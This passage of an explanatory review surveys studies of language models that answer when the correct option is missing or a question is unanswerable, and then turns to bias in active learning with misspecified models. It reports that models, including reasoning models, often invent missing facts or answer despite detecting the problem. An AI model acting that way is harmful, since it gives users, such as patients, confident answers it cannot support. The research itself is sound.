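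A model that can't solve a problem may choose an invalid option because it doesn't notice that the right one is missing. To rule this out, Kim and Jung looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs when the right option was included. The rates fell only slightly, to between 8.6% and 45.5%.

Telling models explicitly that there might be no correct option mattered much more than the size of the penalty. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option on 31.2% of the questions it could solve when the prompt mentioned abstention only as part of the scoring rule, compared with 9.1% when the prompt included the explicit instruction. Changing the penalty from −0.5 to −2 changed the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points across the six models that Kim and Jung tested this way.

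The penalty was also milder than it sounds. If an option has probability p of being right, the average score for choosing it is

4 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 5p − 1

The expected score from choosing an option is positive whenever p, the probability that the option is right, is above 0.2. Abstaining is best for someone who knows that every option is wrong, but a model that assigns one option a 25% chance of being right should choose it. Even with a penalty of −2, the threshold is only one third. Choosing an invalid option in this experiment is therefore not evidence of high confidence.

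Some apparent failures are mistakes in the test. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and after Kim and Jung deleted the listed answer, 1:4, the equivalent 15:60 was still an option. They excluded 119 of the original 1,237 questions because the answer key was doubtful or another option might be right. This lowered GPT-5's rate of invalid choices from 17.5% to 11.6%.

Invalid choices were more common in medicine. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, a Stanford University study, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) used 500 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and 490 from African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set and let the models decline to choose. The table shows how often each model chose one of the remaining options on the US-style questions. The safety prompt was an instruction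 to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The results on the African questions were similar. For every model except Grok 3, the safety prompt lowered accuracy on intact questions by only about 1 point, so the models could decline more often and still give nearly as many right answers.

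Kim and Jung checked for other acceptable options, but the two medical studies don't describe such a check, so some of the choices those studies count as wrong may be defensible. A missing answer may also be harder to notice in medicine. A model that calculates 42 can check whether 42 is listed, but the second-best treatment may still look reasonable when the best one is missing. Kim and Jung found a difference in the same direction with GPT-5-mini, which chose an invalid option 46.5% of the time on questions from many subjects and 14.4% of the time in mathematics, though the two sets also differed in the number of options.

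### The same question in different formats

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, show how much these rates depend on the format. They took five questions about one long passage, put all 20 options in a single list, and asked the model to match each question with an answer. Then they deleted the right answers to two of the questions and allowed the model to write "none". They compared this with two ordinary multiple-choice versions of the same questions, one that permitted "none" in the instructions and one that listed "none of these" as an option. The table shows how often four of the 11 models answered a question whose right answer was missing.

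| Model | Shared list | Multiple choice, "none" in the instructions | Multiple choice, "none of these" as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, almost never declined to answer when only the instructions permitted it, but declined more than half the time when declining was one of the listed options. Listing the option probably made declining an ordinary answer. It is unlikely to have given the model much information about whether the passage supported the other answers.

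In Kim and Jung's experiment, the same model chose an invalid option only 11.0% of the time. But Eltahir and colleagues tested reading comprehension with reasoning turned off, while Kim and Jung tested mathematics and let the model reason before it answered. Kim and Jung also excluded nearly a quarter of its replies, which were incomplete or in the wrong format.

A model may abstain often even when the right answer is available, so a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that it has noticed a missing answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests this with eight recent models on questions about Arctic science, replacing the right option with another wrong one. When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra, both from OpenAI. Removing the answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically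 significant for two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Astra abstained far more often than the others, but mostly on questions where it would also have abstained with the right answer present.

The increase in abstention from questions with an answer to those without one is therefore more informative than the abstention rate alone. By this measure, Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better on the shared lists, where it declined 20% of the questions with an answer and 83% of those without one.

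### What a choice says about confidence

A model can choose an option without being confident in it. In an exam with no penalty for mistakes, a student should mark the most likely option even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. Handler and colleagues, Kim and Jung, and Eltahir and colleagues report only which options the models chose. Their results show that models often answer when they should decline, but not how confident the models were. Handler and colleagues also asked the models for a confidence score, but their published results don't include it.

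Tahermazandarani and colleagues reported confidence scores and found that models making similar choices can have very different scores. GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B both chose a wrong option on about 80% of the questions, but a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have stopped most of GPT-5's wrong answers and almost none of Llama's. This difference matters to someone who can see the scores, but a patient who receives only the answer "B" can't tell the two models apart.

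### Missing facts, false premises and unknown answers

Questions can lack an answer for other reasons. A dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram has left out the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use this example to introduce a test of more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions fall into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer
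- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the question leaves out necessary facts
- it is unclear what the user wants

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. Another language model classified the replies, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. Abstention performance was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference. On average, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

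Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1 based on Llama, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Abstention on questions that called for it fell by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. The models often invented the missing facts and then solved the completed problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

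The average of 24% comes from only two pairs of models, but the researchers found a similar effect in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages, when the model learned from example replies and human preferences. It fell in the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check. If all of those problems had solutions, the model was never rewarded in that stage for recognizing an unsolvable one.

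Studies of newer models have found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions did worse on unanswerable questions, relative to their performance on answerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests models that plan a robot's actions, using 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction that the robot should not simply carry out. The best model abstained on 39.0% of them and the worst on 9.2%. Within the GPT-5.4 family, size again made little difference, and models abstained less often when they reasoned more.

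Reasoning need not have this effect if training also rewards abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing. It became much better at both, but it also wrongly declined slightly more questions.

Handler and colleagues also tested free-form medical advice. When a patient's question lacked necessary details but showed no sign of danger, GPT-5.4 answered without asking for them 73% of the time and DeepSeek R1 96% of the time. On potentially urgent questions, failure rates ranged from 5% to 36%. The researchers suggest that models react to signs of danger but not to missing information. However, they graded the two groups differently, passing a model on urgent questions if it sent the patient to seek care, but on the others only if it asked for more details. The ordinary prompt also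 asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions.

### Signs of the problem inside the model

Some models show signs of having detected the problem, then answer anyway. In the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, models expressed uncertainty more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering than in their final answers. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found a similar gap with ambiguous questions. Models often identified the ambiguity when prompted to look for it, but in ordinary question answering they overwhelmingly gave a direct answer. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask what the user meant.

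Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that never appear in its text. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, as the model processes a question. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers, here to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared probes with other signals in five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, using two question sets. SelfAware mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. CREPE contains questions people asked on Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two kinds of question in each set, where 0.5 is chance.

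| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the confidence of the model's answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Classifier using only the words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The probes scored almost perfectly on SelfAware. Its unanswerable questions use different words from the answerable ones, so the wording alone is enough to get most of that performance without a language model. CREPE is the fairer test because both kinds of question come from the same forum. The probes did only moderately well on it, though still better than the wording alone and much better than the model's confidence. When asked directly whether a question's premises were sound, the models usually said yes. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to questions with sound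 premises and 0.84 to those with false premises.

Answer confidence did poorly at separating answerable from unanswerable questions on SelfAware, partly because the models were weak. Their confidence was higher when they answered correctly, but about equally low for wrong answers and for unanswerable questions. They got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, so their confidence was low on most of those too. If confidence separates right answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.8, but separates wrong answers from them no better than chance, the AUROC for all answerable questions is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 for a model that is right 30% of the time and 0.77 for one that is right 90% of the time. Confidence may therefore be a better warning in stronger models, although weakness would not explain the result on CREPE, where models answered questions with false premises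 as fluently as sound ones.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about whether a question is answerable, but not that the model uses it. When Wagner prompted a model to check premises, the model challenged sound ones as readily as false ones. Giving the same prompt only when the probe indicated a problem tripled the share of challenges that were justified. The information could improve the model's behavior, but extracting it required training a separate classifier.

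### Does grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, argues that models guess because the tests on which developers compete reward guessing. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its average score is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

Abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options. One declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at random on those 40, gets about 10 right and scores about 70, so it ranks higher even though it knows no more and has given about 30 wrong answers.

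Kalai and colleagues reviewed the tests on several popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no such credit, including *Humanity's Last Exam*. The leaderboard for that exam publishes calibration errors, but a model's accuracy score is the same whether it guesses wrongly or declines to answer.

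A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining costs nothing, Chow's rule makes a guess worthwhile only when

p > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of one third of a point per wrong answer would remove the guessing model's advantage, since its 30 wrong answers would cancel the 10 points it had gained. To discourage answers from models that are less than 75% sure, a test would need a penalty of 3 points, and a 90% threshold would need a penalty of 9 points.

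The argument explains the medical and mathematical results only indirectly. When a question has no right answer, this kind of grading gives 0 for both guessing and abstaining, so a model gains nothing by guessing. The habit of guessing would have to carry over from answerable questions. The argument also does not explain high stated confidence, because the usual tests do not score it. It fits GPT-5, which chose a wrong medical option with reduced confidence, better than it fits Mistral 7B, which was almost certain of every choice.

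Developers might also be able to teach abstention without changing the tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) considers this objection but argues that better training and better grading are both necessary. It would count as evidence against that view if a model whose developers had changed only its training made errors on fewer than 10% of questions in a demanding test of abstention. *Abstain-R1* shows that rewarding abstention can change a small model's behavior, but its improvement does not settle whether training alone is enough for larger models.

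Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns the scores that developers use to train and select models. Kim and Jung changed only a scoring rule in the prompt, after training, so their finding that the size of the penalty hardly mattered does not test this argument. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

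## What goes wrong when a learner with a wrong model chooses its own data?

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) points out that an active learner uses its model both to choose which examples people will label and to learn from the labels. A false assumption can therefore do damage at both steps. The learner may collect unrepresentative examples and then misinterpret them, ending up less accurate but more certain than a learner trained on random examples.

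### How the learner chooses

In active learning, the learner scores each possible next input by how useful its label would be and picks the input with the highest score. A person or an experiment supplies the label, the learner updates its model, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. The inputs may be unlabeled photographs or the settings of an experiment, such as when to draw a blood sample.

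The score is often the expected information gain (EIG), which Sloman and colleagues call the dominant criterion in many fields, particularly the behavioral sciences. For a possible input x,

EIG(x) = average of log [ p(θ | D, x, y) / p(θ | D) ]

The ratio compares the weight of a parameter setting θ after a new label y with its weight before. The gain is large when the label is likely to concentrate the posterior. The learner doesn't know the label yet, so it averages over the labels its own model predicts, which are the wrong labels if the model is wrong.

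For the straight-line model y = βx, with noise of standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to

EIG(x) = ½ log ( 1 + x² × s² / σ² )

where s is the current standard deviation of β. The gain is largest at the input farthest from zero. This is sensible if the line really is straight, because the same amount of noise tilts a line less when the point is far from the origin. Like the width of the posterior, the gain doesn't depend on the labels, so an experimenter could list all the inputs in advance.

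### One hundred labels at the same point

The earlier example fitted a straight line y = βx to the curve y = x². Here the noise (0.5) and flat prior are the same, but the inputs of interest lie evenly between 0 and 3. After one label at x = 3, a second label there would add 0.5 bits of information about β, compared with 0.08 bits for a label at x = 1. The criterion selects x = 3 every time. The table compares typical results from these labels with those from evenly spread labels. Both errors are averages over the whole range and exclude noise.

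| | 100 labels at x = 3 | 100 labels spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of β | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Standard deviation of β | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| Mean squared error that the posterior implies | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| Actual mean squared error | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| New observations inside the 95% intervals | 27% | 55% |

Both learners are overconfident, but the active one is more so. Its posterior implies an error one third the size of the error implied by the other learner's posterior, but its actual error is 2.7 times the other learner's.

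The active learner's data also contain no sign of the mistake. The line meets the curve at x = 3, so its predictions there are right on average, and the scatter around them matches the assumed noise. A developer who collected more labels at x = 3 would find about 95% of them inside the 95% intervals. With evenly spread labels, the average squared distance from the line is about 1.26, five times what the noise alone would produce, and an ordinary check of the fit would reveal the problem.

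Choosing x = 3 would be a good strategy if the model were right. The criterion also selects x = 3 for a learner that fits y = βx², and the expected error is then a fifth of what evenly spread labels would give.

The choice of inputs does lasting harm only when the model is wrong, because it then changes the answer on which the learner converges. For the straight line, with many labels, the estimate approaches

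β* = (average of x³) / (average of x²)

where both averages are over the labeled inputs. This is 3 when every label is at x = 3 and 2.25 when the labels are evenly spread. The correct model converges on β = 1 wherever the labels are (except at x = 0, where they carry no information).

The way a learner chooses its data can mislead it when its model is wrong, because every setting of the model is then wrong and the choice of inputs determines which one the posterior favors. An old Bayesian argument for ignoring the choice is that the probability of choosing an input depends on earlier data but not directly on the unknown parameters, so it cancels out of the posterior. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* reports that MacKay noticed the sampling bias in 1992 but dismissed it for this kind of reason, and argues that his reasoning assumes a well-specified model. The cancellation still holds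 for a false model, but it doesn't remove this effect.

### Simulations with curves and gambles

Sloman and colleagues tested this with simulated experiments in which the truth was a quadratic curve. The learner fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic to 100 labels, choosing inputs either to maximize the expected information gain or at random. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each kind. Only the straight line was misspecified, since a cubic can match a quadratic by setting the coefficient of its cubic term to zero. With the quadratic and the cubic, active learning reduced the error faster than random sampling, and both approached the best result the model could achieve. With the straight line, active learning gave worse predictions than random sampling.

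The researchers scored each learner by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to new observations. This penalty is high when a prediction is far from the truth, and higher still when the learner is also very certain. The study therefore measured a mixture of prediction error and overconfidence and did not separate them. It defined active learning bias as the relative excess over the best possible result:

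bias = (average penalty after active learning) / (average penalty of the best setting) − 1

The bias grew with the degree of misspecification, which the researchers measured as the KL divergence between the truth and the best setting of the model. They found the same pattern when they fitted a quadratic to a cubic truth. A learner of this type chooses the same inputs whatever the truth is, so the bias grew because the same unrepresentative inputs do more harm when the model fits badly, and not because a more mistaken model chooses worse inputs, as the researchers had expected. In the earlier example, if the truth were y = x + a × x², the mean squared error would be 2.7 × a² for the active learner and 1.0 × a² with evenly spread labels. Doubling the curvature would quadruple both errors and the gap between them.

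When the researchers raised the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100, its true value, to 1,000, the bias disappeared and active learning did about as well as random sampling. The change could have worked by changing which inputs were chosen or by making the predictions less certain. To find out which, the researchers kept the inputs chosen under the lower value and used the higher value only to fit the model. The bias fell by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the improvement came from less certain predictions.

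However, assuming more noise, like lowering the learning rate, widens the intervals without correcting the predictions. In the y = x² example, raising the assumed noise from 0.5 to 5 would reduce the bias from 1.23 to 0.01 by the formula above, but the estimate of β would still be 3 and the mean squared error would still be 2.7. The 95% interval for a new observation would widen from about ±1 to about ±10, which would contain practically every observation and make the learner underconfident. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions researchers can draw from limited data. They also suggest testing the model for misspecification, using more flexible models, and adding exploratory trials.

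For a more practical test, they simulated people who accept or refuse gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The learner assumed a simple form of expected utility theory, in which the value of winning G with probability p and otherwise losing L is

value = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

and the person accepts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−value)). The learner had to infer α from the answers to 100 questions, chosen from 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed this theory, choosing the questions by information gain was faster than choosing them at random and just as accurate in the end.

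The researchers then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better by giving losses extra weight and distorting probabilities. If a loss counts 1.5 times as much as an equal gain, α is 0.5, and probabilities are not distorted, the person accepts the $10 gamble 31% of the time. The learner's model values this gamble at zero and predicts a 50% chance of acceptance for every α, so no setting can match the person's behavior. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, the questions the learner chose gave worse predictions than random ones. The bias again tended to grow with misspecification, though less consistently, and assuming noisier choices again reduced it.

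Researchers in psychology and medicine often interpret a parameter such as α as a fact about a person, for example their willingness to take risks. A precise but biased estimate could then lead to a poor treatment recommendation even if no one used the model to make predictions.

### A learner's estimate of its own error

The comparison in Sugiyama's *Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (2005) comes closest to measuring overconfidence. He studied a traditional criterion that estimates the learner's future error as the variance of its prediction, averaged over the inputs of interest, and chooses the inputs that minimize this estimate. In the y = x² example, the estimate would be the implied error of 0.0008.

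The truth in his main experiment was

y = 1 − x + x² + δ × x³

and the learner fitted a quadratic to 100 labels, so the model was correct only if δ was zero. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. The inputs of interest followed a normal distribution, and the learner could choose how widely to spread its own inputs around the same center. The table gives the average squared error over 100 runs, multiplied by 1,000.

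| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.04 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, ordinary fit | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |
| Chosen inputs, ordinary fit | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
| Chosen inputs, weighted fit | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |

Compared with using random inputs, letting the learner choose its inputs halved the error when the model was correct (δ = 0) but made it 44 times as large when δ = 0.5, although the latter result varied greatly from run to run. The learner's estimate of its own error depends only on the inputs and the noise, so it is the same for every δ. That estimate is about 1.3 on the table's scale, which is accurate when δ = 0 but more than 200 times too low when δ = 0.5.

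Even a slight misspecification made the chosen inputs worse than random ones. With δ = 0.04, the extra term changes the curve by at most 0.04 between x = −1 and x = 1, which is much less than the noise, and the curve looks almost quadratic.

The harm was milder on eight benchmark datasets, where the learner chose 1,000 of 8,192 examples. The traditional criterion's error ranged from 12% lower to 26% higher than the error from choosing inputs at random. So a wrong model can make active learning very harmful, but these datasets do not suggest that it usually does.

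### Giving the chosen examples different weights

The weighted fit in Sugiyama's experiment corrects for the choice of inputs. It multiplies each example's squared error by

weight(x) = p_target(x) / p_training(x)

so that an input counts for less if the learner chose it more often than it occurs among the inputs of interest. With many labels, the weighted fit approaches the setting that is best for those inputs, even if the model is wrong. On the eight datasets, with a criterion designed for the weighted fit, active learning had an error about 5% to 11% lower than random sampling. It beat the traditional criterion on five of the eight.

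Weighting can't help a learner that places every label at x = 3, because there are no labels from the rest of the range to weight more heavily. Suppose instead that the learner places 90 labels at x = 3 and 10 at random between 0 and 3. An ordinary fit puts β at about 2.97, with a mean squared error of about 2.6, hardly better than before. The weighted fit gives each random label a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of almost zero. Its error averages roughly 1.2, but it has in effect discarded 90 of the 100 labels. Weighting generally makes estimates more variable in this way, which is why the ordinary fit did better in Sugiyama's experiment when the model was correct.

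Bach, in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (2006), extended this approach to a broader family of models. He derived unbiased estimates of a misspecified model's performance and of the expected reduction in its error from one more label. His analysis allows each choice of input to depend on earlier ones, as it does in real active learning.

Most applications choose from a fixed pool of unlabeled examples and never choose the same one twice, so the probabilities change after every label and the simple ratio is no longer unbiased. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* derives a weight for this case. If the pool has N examples, the learner will label M of them, and it chose the m-th with probability q, then

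weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [ 1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1 ]

Random choice gives every example a weight of 1. If the learner labels 100 examples from a pool of 10,000, the first one chosen gets a weight of 0.11 if it was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random choice, and 9.9 if it was a tenth as likely. The weights remove all of the bias only if every example in the pool has some chance of being chosen. A learner that would otherwise always pick the highest-scoring example can meet this condition by occasionally choosing at random.

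These weights clearly helped linear regression come close to the best possible fit with only a few labels. With neural networks, they made no difference or slightly worsened the predictions, even though they removed the statistical bias. The proposed explanation is that two errors had been canceling out. An active learner picks unusual, difficult examples, so the average loss on its training data is higher than on typical data. A flexible network also overfits, which makes its training loss lower than its loss on new data. The weights correct only the first error, so it no longer offsets the second.

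The choice of data also matters less for a flexible model. A straight line has one slope for the whole range, so a label at x = 3 changes the prediction at x = 1. In a large network, an example mostly affects predictions for similar inputs, so the network can fit one region without losing accuracy in another. These experiments show that active learning bias can be harmless or helpful for prediction, but they measured only loss and accuracy, not calibration, so they don't show that the network's confidence was justified.

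Overfitting to the training data is not a concern when the chosen labels are used only to test a finished model, so the same study recommends weighting in that case. Without weighting, a test on deliberately difficult examples would make the model look worse than it is.

### Changing which data the learner collects

Tang and colleagues changed the criterion that chooses the data instead of reweighting the data afterward. They start by splitting the mean squared error into three parts. Let f be the truth, f̄ the prediction of the model's best setting, and f̂ the learner's prediction. Then, averaging over the inputs of interest,

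error = average of (f̄ − f)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f) × (f̂ − f̄)

The first part is the error from using a wrong model, which no choice of data can reduce. The second is the error from failing to find the model's best setting. The third depends on whether these two errors are in the same direction. Suppose that at some input the truth is 7 and the best setting predicts 5. Predictions of 6 and 4 are equally far from the best setting's prediction, but a learner that predicts 6 has a squared error of 1, because its two errors partly cancel, while one that predicts 4 has a squared error of 9.

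In the y = x² example, the active learner's error of 2.7 splits into 1.01, 1.69 and 0. The third part is always zero for linear regression when the best setting is the least-squares fit to the inputs of interest, because the remaining misfit is then uncorrelated with anything the model can express. This part can matter for nonlinear models.

Their new criterion multiplies the expected information gain by two factors:

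score(x) = EIG(x) × [ 1 − λ × (distance with x) / (distance without x) ] × S(x)

The distance measures how much the chosen inputs differ from the inputs of interest, so the first factor favors inputs that make the data more representative. A larger λ gives this factor more influence. The second factor, S(x), lies between 0 and 1. The method calculates it by training a second model to fit the same labels but disagree with the learner's predictions. S(x) is high where the two models disagree by much more than a threshold τ. S(x) is meant to find inputs where the learner's two errors point in the same direction, so that a label would correct the more harmful kind of error.

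The argument for the second factor has a gap. Tang and colleagues present a theorem that a large enough distance between the learner's prediction and the best setting's guarantees that the errors point in the same direction, but distance does not determine direction. For example, if the truth is 7, and the best setting predicts 5 and is never off by more than 2 anywhere, then the theorem's lowest threshold is 4. A learner that predicts 10 exceeds that threshold, because it is 5 away from the best setting's prediction, yet the errors point in opposite directions. Evidence for this factor therefore has to come from experiments.

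The researchers compared the full criterion with information gain alone, with random choice, and with a version that had only the first factor. They used three simulated problems:

- fitting a straight line to a quadratic curve with 10 labels
- locating two sources of sound with 30 measurements, using wrong values for the strength of the sources and the background level
- predicting the concentration of a drug from 10 blood samples, using a model with two routes of absorption when there was only one

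With suitable settings, the full criterion had the lowest mean squared error on all three problems. In the sound and drug problems, it also chose the least representative inputs of the four methods, so its success can't come only from making the data resemble the inputs of interest. On the straight-line problem, the third part of the error is zero, so the improvement must have come from getting closer to the best line, not from errors canceling out. When the model was correct, all the methods had similar errors on the curve-fitting problem.

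The advantage over random choice shrank but did not disappear when the researchers added a cubic term to the curve, which made the straight line a worse fit. The advantage also depended on λ and τ. With λ = 1, the full criterion did better than random choice on the drug problem but worse on the sound problem. With λ = 0.25, it did worse than random choice on the drug problem. The best threshold was 0.5 for the straight line and 10 for the drug model with λ = 1.

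All these comparisons used squared error, which ignores how certain the learner is, so they don't show whether the new criterion reduces overconfidence. Tang and colleagues leave choosing λ and τ automatically to future work. A user who has only the labels the learner chose can't easily tell which settings predict best elsewhere.

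## What have active-learning experiments found beyond simple models?

Active learning can work very well with large models and real data. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) credits it with cutting the number of labels needed by about a factor of ten on tasks such as sorting texts by topic and recognizing objects. But in the paper's own experiments on answering questions about pictures, active learning was usually no better than choosing examples at random. Most active-learning experiments measure only accuracy, so they show whether the learner chose useful examples but not whether its confidence was justified.

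### Questions that the model cannot learn to answer

In visual question answering, a system receives a photograph and a question such as "What is on the shelf?" and picks an answer from a fixed list. Karamcheti and colleagues tested five models, ranging from a logistic regression to LXMERT, a transformer pre-trained on pictures and text. Each run began with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool. The learner then selected more examples for labeling, in batches of 10% of the pool, and they retrained the model after each batch.

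The researchers compared eight ways of choosing which questions to label, with random choice as the baseline. Two methods pick the questions on which the model's probabilities show the most uncertainty. Two more run the network several times with random parts switched off, and one of these, called BALD, picks questions on which the runs disagree. The other three pick questions unlike those already labeled.

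| Dataset | Questions in the pool | Possible answers | Active learning compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Sports | 5,000 | 20 | Mostly equal or worse |
| VQA-Food | 4,000 | 20 | Similar to VQA-Sports |
| VQA-2 | 400,000 | 3,130 | No better |
| GQA | 900,000 | 1,842 | Equal or slightly worse |

The researchers built the two small datasets to test whether the long list of possible answers caused the poor results, and found that it didn't. Active learning's best result was a slight advantage over random choice on VQA-Sports, with one method and one model. On the same dataset, LXMERT did worse with active learning than with random choice.

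To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole VQA-2 pool and recorded the probability it assigned to the right answer each time it saw an example. For 25% to 30% of the examples, this probability stayed low throughout training. The researchers call these examples collective outliers because they form groups that differ from the rest of the data. In VQA-2, they include questions that require reading words in the picture or knowing outside facts, such as what the symbol on a car's hood stands for. In GQA, they include questions that have several correct answers or take several steps of reasoning.

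The model stays uncertain about these questions no matter how many it sees, so an active learner keeps requesting their labels. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions are unlearnable and the learner requests 100 labels at a time, starting with the questions it is least sure of. In the worst case, its first three batches contain only unlearnable questions, whereas 300 questions chosen at random would include about 210 learnable ones. BALD should in principle avoid questions that are merely noisy, because its runs should all give similarly uncertain predictions, but their predictions differed on many of the hard questions.

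The researchers removed half of the pool, starting with the examples on which the model's confidence in the right answer stayed low. Active learning then became up to two or three times as efficient as random choice. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. This is strong evidence that the contents of the pool were the problem, but removing examples this way isn't a remedy, because it requires labels for the whole pool. Outliers may not be the whole explanation. If they make up at most 30% of the pool, at least two fifths of the removed examples were not outliers.

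The models' low confidence on the outliers was justified, because they got those questions wrong, but it was a poor basis for choosing which labels would help them improve. These results therefore don't show that the models were overconfident.

### When abstention saves labels

A learner that may decline to answer doesn't need to settle every hard case. Suppose the right answer for one kind of input is "yes" 51% of the time. Distinguishing this from 49% with about 98% reliability takes roughly 10,000 labels, and the reward is tiny, because the better answer is still wrong 49% of the time. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, Zhu and Nowak (2022) avoid this expense by charging slightly less for abstaining than for a random guess:

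error = P(answers and is wrong) + (½ − γ) × P(abstains)

With γ = 0.05, abstaining has a loss of 0.45, while even the best answer has an expected loss of 0.49. The learner therefore only has to establish that the probability of "yes" lies between 0.45 and 0.55. About 600 labels are enough to estimate a probability of 0.51 to within 0.04.

Their algorithm keeps every candidate function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. For each new input, the lowest and highest probabilities that these functions give to "yes" form an interval, which determines what the learner does. With γ = 0.05, for example:

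| Interval for the probability of "yes" | Action |
|---|---|
| 0.47 to 0.53 | Abstain without asking for a label |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | Answer "yes" without asking for a label |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | Ask for a label |

Zhu and Nowak prove that when a learner can abstain, the number of labels it needs grows only with a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted excess error. Without abstention, the number can grow as fast as 1/ε² in the worst case. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies 1/ε² by 100 but log(1/ε) by only 1.5. The saving also depends on the penalty for abstaining. The bound contains a factor of 1/γ², where a smaller γ means a larger penalty, so lowering γ from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies that factor by 25.

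This guarantee measures excess error against the best classifier that must always answer. The advantage disappears when the comparison is with the best classifier that may also abstain. The learner would then have to identify exactly which inputs lie on the border between answering and abstaining, which is as hard as telling 51% from 49%.

Zhu and Nowak also prove that a learner that requests a label for every uncertain input can waste labels on inputs where neither answer is much better than the other. For any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which such a learner has an excess error of at least order 1/B, while Zhu and Nowak's learner reaches the target. In his dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) extends the savings from abstention to neural networks.

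This resembles what happened with questions about pictures, but the theorem doesn't apply there directly. It covers problems with two possible answers, and its main guarantee assumes that one of the candidate functions gives the true probabilities. A question that requires reading a sign has a clear answer for anyone who can read, but a model that lacks this ability cannot represent the truth. Zhu and Nowak do offer an extension for misspecified models.

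If the assumption is false, the algorithm can also stop requesting labels too early. Suppose every candidate function that fits the labels puts the probability of "yes" between 0.6 and 0.9 for some group of inputs, but the true probability is 0.3. The algorithm answers "yes" for those inputs and never requests a label that could reveal the mistake.

### Errors made with high confidence

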